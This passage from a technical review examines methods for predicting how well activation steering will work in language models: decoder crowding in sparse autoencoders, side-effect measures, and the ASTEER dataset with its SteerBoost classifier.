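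| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 75 | 3% | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 100 | 46% | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen 3 8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | 113 | 13% | +0.275 | about 0.01 |

Khan and colleagues emphasise the last column, but a user can't know in advance which features will never reach the threshold. The correlation over all tested features is therefore the fairer measure. At layer 22 of the 2B model, it is less than half as strong as the correlation in the last column, so crowding was a poor predictor of which features failed there. The strongest result, at layer 20 of the 9B model, is nearly the same by either measure.

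In Llama the relationship is weaker but still statistically significant, and similarity with the single nearest neighbour is a slightly better predictor at layer 15 (−0.266). In Qwen, crowding predicts only whether a feature reaches the threshold, and the sign is reversed because the features that never reached it tended to be more crowded. Among those that did reach it, crowding did not predict cost. Khan and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to how its autoencoder was trained, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama autoencoder used the same general training method and shows the usual sign.

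The signal also disappears at layer 24, the deepest layer tested in the 2B model. The same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly there as at layer 22, and the text often became incoherent. The signal may therefore have disappeared because of the chosen strengths rather than the geometry.

### From a ranking to a coefficient

Crowding does not give a usable coefficient, even where it ranks features fairly well. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the logarithm of the cost from the geometric measures and a measure of how often features activate together. On features left out of the fit, R², the share of variance explained, was between −0.005 and 0.068 in four Gemma conditions and −0.698 at layer 36 of the 9B model. A negative value means that guessing the average cost would have been more accurate.

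Khan and colleagues attribute the low R² to the coarse grid of coefficients. But the rank correlations use the same coarse costs, so the grid alone doesn't explain why they look so much better than R². A curved relationship or a few features with very high costs could also lower R².

Predicting the cost precisely would have gained little. At layer 20 of the 2B model with the smaller dictionary, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold had a cost of 2, 3 or 5, so always guessing 3 would have been at most one grid step off for those 87.

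How the study measured refusals adds uncertainty. It counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". In a check on 160 answers, nearly every answer flagged was a real refusal, but the method found only 57.5% of the refusals. If it misses the same share for every feature, a recorded rise of ten points corresponds to a real rise of about 17.

Khan and colleagues expect the missed refusals to have weakened their correlations, which is plausible if the errors are random. But some features may make the model refuse in words that the classifier doesn't recognise, so they would look less effective than they are. If those features are also less crowded, the errors could have strengthened the correlations.

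The full procedure required running the model as well as using its weights. The researchers first found the 300 features that were most active on safety-related prompts compared with neutral text, then steered with each one and discarded those that barely changed the output. They tested crowding only as a way to rank the features that passed both filters, not as a way to find them in the full dictionary.

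### Why crowded features might be cheaper

If two decoder directions of length 1 have cosine similarity c, adding λ times one of them also moves the activation by λc along the other. With c = 0.4 and λ = 5, that is 2 units. Khan and colleagues suggest that a crowded feature's neighbours also promote refusal, so a smaller λ is enough.

The model doesn't contain the autoencoder's dictionary. To first order, steering changes the measured behaviour on a prompt x by λ g(x)·d, where λ is the steering strength, d is the chosen decoder direction and g(x) is the gradient of the behaviour. This formula doesn't include d's neighbours in the dictionary, so crowding can help predict this effect only as an indirect sign that d points in a direction the later layers use for refusal. There is no reason to expect the same correlation for a behaviour when the neighbouring features do something unrelated.

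Khan and colleagues checked whether the neighbours were related to refusal at layer 20 of the 9B model. The neighbours of cheap features had an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of expensive ones. This fits their explanation, but they defined the refusal direction as the average of the tested features' decoder directions. A feature close to that average would naturally have neighbours close to it too, whether or not the average direction causes refusals. A refusal vector computed from contrast pairs would be more independent of the tested features.

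### Why cheap need not mean precise

The overlap that might make steering easy could also disturb other behaviours. Khan and colleagues did not test for side effects, but Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction with a coefficient of 1 on Wikipedia passages and counted how many features at a later layer changed noticeably. Duan also computed a separate stability score, which measured how similar the change in the logits was across passages.

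In GPT-2 small, crowded features changed more of the later features (rank correlation 0.466). In Pythia 70M, their effects were less stable (−0.360). Crowding was not the best predictor in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the decoder direction's direct effect on the logits best predicted how many features changed (0.464).

Some of these correlations may arise because features with stronger effects change more of everything, so Duan also divided the number of later features changed by the size of the effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, features that the geometric measures had marked as clean changed 13% fewer later features per unit of effect than those marked as messy, and they were more stable. In Llama, features selected using a broader set of measures changed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect, but they were no more stable.

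Side effects also occur in practical uses of feature steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying a refusal feature made a model harder to trick into harmful answers but lowered its scores on unrelated benchmarks. Amplifying a philosophy feature also lowered those scores. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found more unintended changes than intended ones when steering a model that writes radiology reports. Steering had no observable effect in about 35% of cases, and the result depended on both the feature and the report.

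### A collection of 1.4 million steered answers

Crowding depends only on the feature, so, like a dataset score, it doesn't vary with the prompt. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead predict the outcome of steering for one prompt at one strength. They first built ASTEER, a collection of about 1.4 million steered answers from Qwen 3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, covering 150 concepts and 50 everyday prompts.

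For each concept they made one steering vector from the mean difference between 50 positive and 50 negative texts, and another from the weights of a linear probe trained on the same texts. They tested the mean differences at 45 strengths and the probe vectors at 18. GPT-5 nano then gave each answer one of three labels:

- under-steer, if the answer is coherent but lacks the concept
- success, if it shows the concept and still answers the prompt
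- over-steer, if it no longer answers the prompt coherently.

On a sample of 600 answers, these labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The concepts fall into three levels. Low-level concepts concern form, such as using emojis or writing in capitals. Mid-level concepts concern tone or structure, such as being sarcastic or giving a warning. High-level concepts concern a persona, topic or overall format, such as answering like a lawyer. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled successful.

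| Model | Vector | All concepts | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Mean difference | 19 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Probe | 11 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mean difference | 22 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe | 23 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mean difference | 16 | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 18 | 10 | 25 | 22 |

These figures are averages over all strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong. If steering works perfectly on a prompt at only 9 of the 45 strengths, that prompt contributes 20%, so the table greatly understates how often steering works at a well-chosen strength. The averages are also a poor comparison of the two kinds of vector, because each had its own set of strengths. They exclude combinations of prompt and concept where the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

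Fan and colleagues conclude that linear steering vectors capture surface properties of text less well than abstract ones, but the low-level concepts are also stricter. Several require an exact count, such as three bullet points, or a particular opening phrase, while one passing reference is enough for "mentions machine learning". A vector applied with equal strength at every token is badly suited to producing something exactly three times.

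As the strength increased, under-steering became rarer and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and much wider for others. It also varied between prompts, but less.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues' predictor, SteerBoost, needs only the first six tokens of a steered answer. The model generates these tokens with steering on, then processes them again without steering. Because the tokens are the same both times, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering vector.

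At the steered layer this difference is exactly λs. At later layers it shows what the model has done with the push, which the contrast activations at one layer cannot reveal. With ã for the steered activation and a for the unsteered one, SteerBoost uses four main measurements:

- the cosine similarity between ã and the steering vector
- the cosine similarity between the change, ã − a, and the steering vector
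- the length of the change
- the cosine similarity between ã and a.

The classifier takes these measurements at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 and at seven layers, starting with the steered layer. It also uses how they change from token to token, the length of the steering vector and the steering strength. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Over-steered answers were common and successes were rare, so plain accuracy would be misleading. Fan and colleagues report macro-F1 instead. For each label, precision is the share of predictions of that label that are right, and recall is the share of answers with that label that the classifier finds. The F1 score combines them:

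F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 60 of 100 answers are over-steered, 25 under-steered and 15 successful, a classifier that always predicts over-steering is right 60% of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for over-steering and 0 for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.25.

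Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and kept 30 for testing. They also tested it on the 120 training concepts, using prompts left out of training. The table includes results for a classifier that uses only the vector's length and the steering strength, with no activations.

| Vector and model | All measurements, seen concepts | All measurements, unseen concepts | Length and strength only, seen | Length and strength only, unseen |
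|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Mean difference, Gemma | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference, Llama | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Probe, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Probe, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Probe, Llama | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

For seen concepts, the trees can achieve much of their performance without activations. Each concept's vector has its own length, so the trees can identify the concept from the length and use what they learned about which strengths work for it. This doesn't work for unseen concepts, where adding the activations raises macro-F1 by 0.08 to 0.17 for mean differences. That increase is better evidence that the early tokens contain information about the outcome.

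SteerBoost correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers. It was worst at recognising successes, misclassifying 20% to 37% of them as under-steered. Some of these are probably borderline cases. Similarly, when Billa sorted failed prompts by five measurements, 10% to 35% of the failures looked just like successes, and the correct token typically ranked second to fifth.

For mean differences, the first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the total importance that the trees assigned to the measurements. The two cosine similarities with the steering vector mattered most, so the direction of the change was more informative than its size. No single layer stood out. These importance scores are only a rough guide, because the measurements overlap heavily and the trees may rely on one when another would have worked as well.

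A linear probe on a single steered activation is a simpler alternative to SteerBoost. With the best token and layer, the probe was competitive on seen concepts, but its macro-F1 fell by about 0.09 to 0.13 on unseen ones. The best token and layer also varied by model.

### Finding a strength that works

SteerBoost can shorten the search for a steering strength. For each prompt and concept, it uses the first few tokens to estimate the chance of success at every strength. The experimenter then generates full answers at the most promising strengths, up to 20, and stops when one succeeds.

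With mean-difference vectors, SteerBoost reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. But few people would search exhaustively. A simpler method is to start with the weakest steering strength and increase it until an answer succeeds. SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as this simpler method, so the realistic reduction in tokens is nearer 60% than 89%.

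The search still needs a judge to decide whether each full answer succeeds. SteerBoost also needs labelled training data, and generating it took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and vector type. Generating this data is worthwhile only if someone will steer the same model many times.

### What each predictor needs beforehand

| Predictor | Needed for a new case | Prepared in advance | Prediction |
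|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder crowding | Decoder weights | A trained sparse autoencoder | Which features need a weaker push |
| Agreement, d' or SNR | Activations on contrasting examples | Nothing beyond labelled examples | How well a dataset will steer at a given layer |
| SteerBoost | A steering vector and six steered tokens per strength | Many labelled steered answers | Whether one answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered |

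Crowding takes the least compute once an autoencoder exists, but its results on a single behaviour are mixed. Agreement and SNR, which Bhattarai and Alhanai tested on six models, have a better record across behaviours but give the same prediction for every prompt. SteerBoost uses measurements from the later layers during steering, so its predictions can vary with the prompt and steering strength, but it can't make them before steering begins.

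Nobody has compared the three on the same cases, but ASTEER would allow part of that comparison. Its 50 positive and 50 negative texts per concept are enough to estimate d' and SNR, preferably with separate texts for building the vector and measuring the separation. With the activations from these texts, researchers could test whether steering works over a wider range of strengths for better-separated concepts. The test would cover 150 concepts, about four times as many cases as the studies by Braun or by Bhattarai and Alhanai. Adding d' to SteerBoost's measurements would also show whether d' still improves prediction once the first few steered tokens are available.
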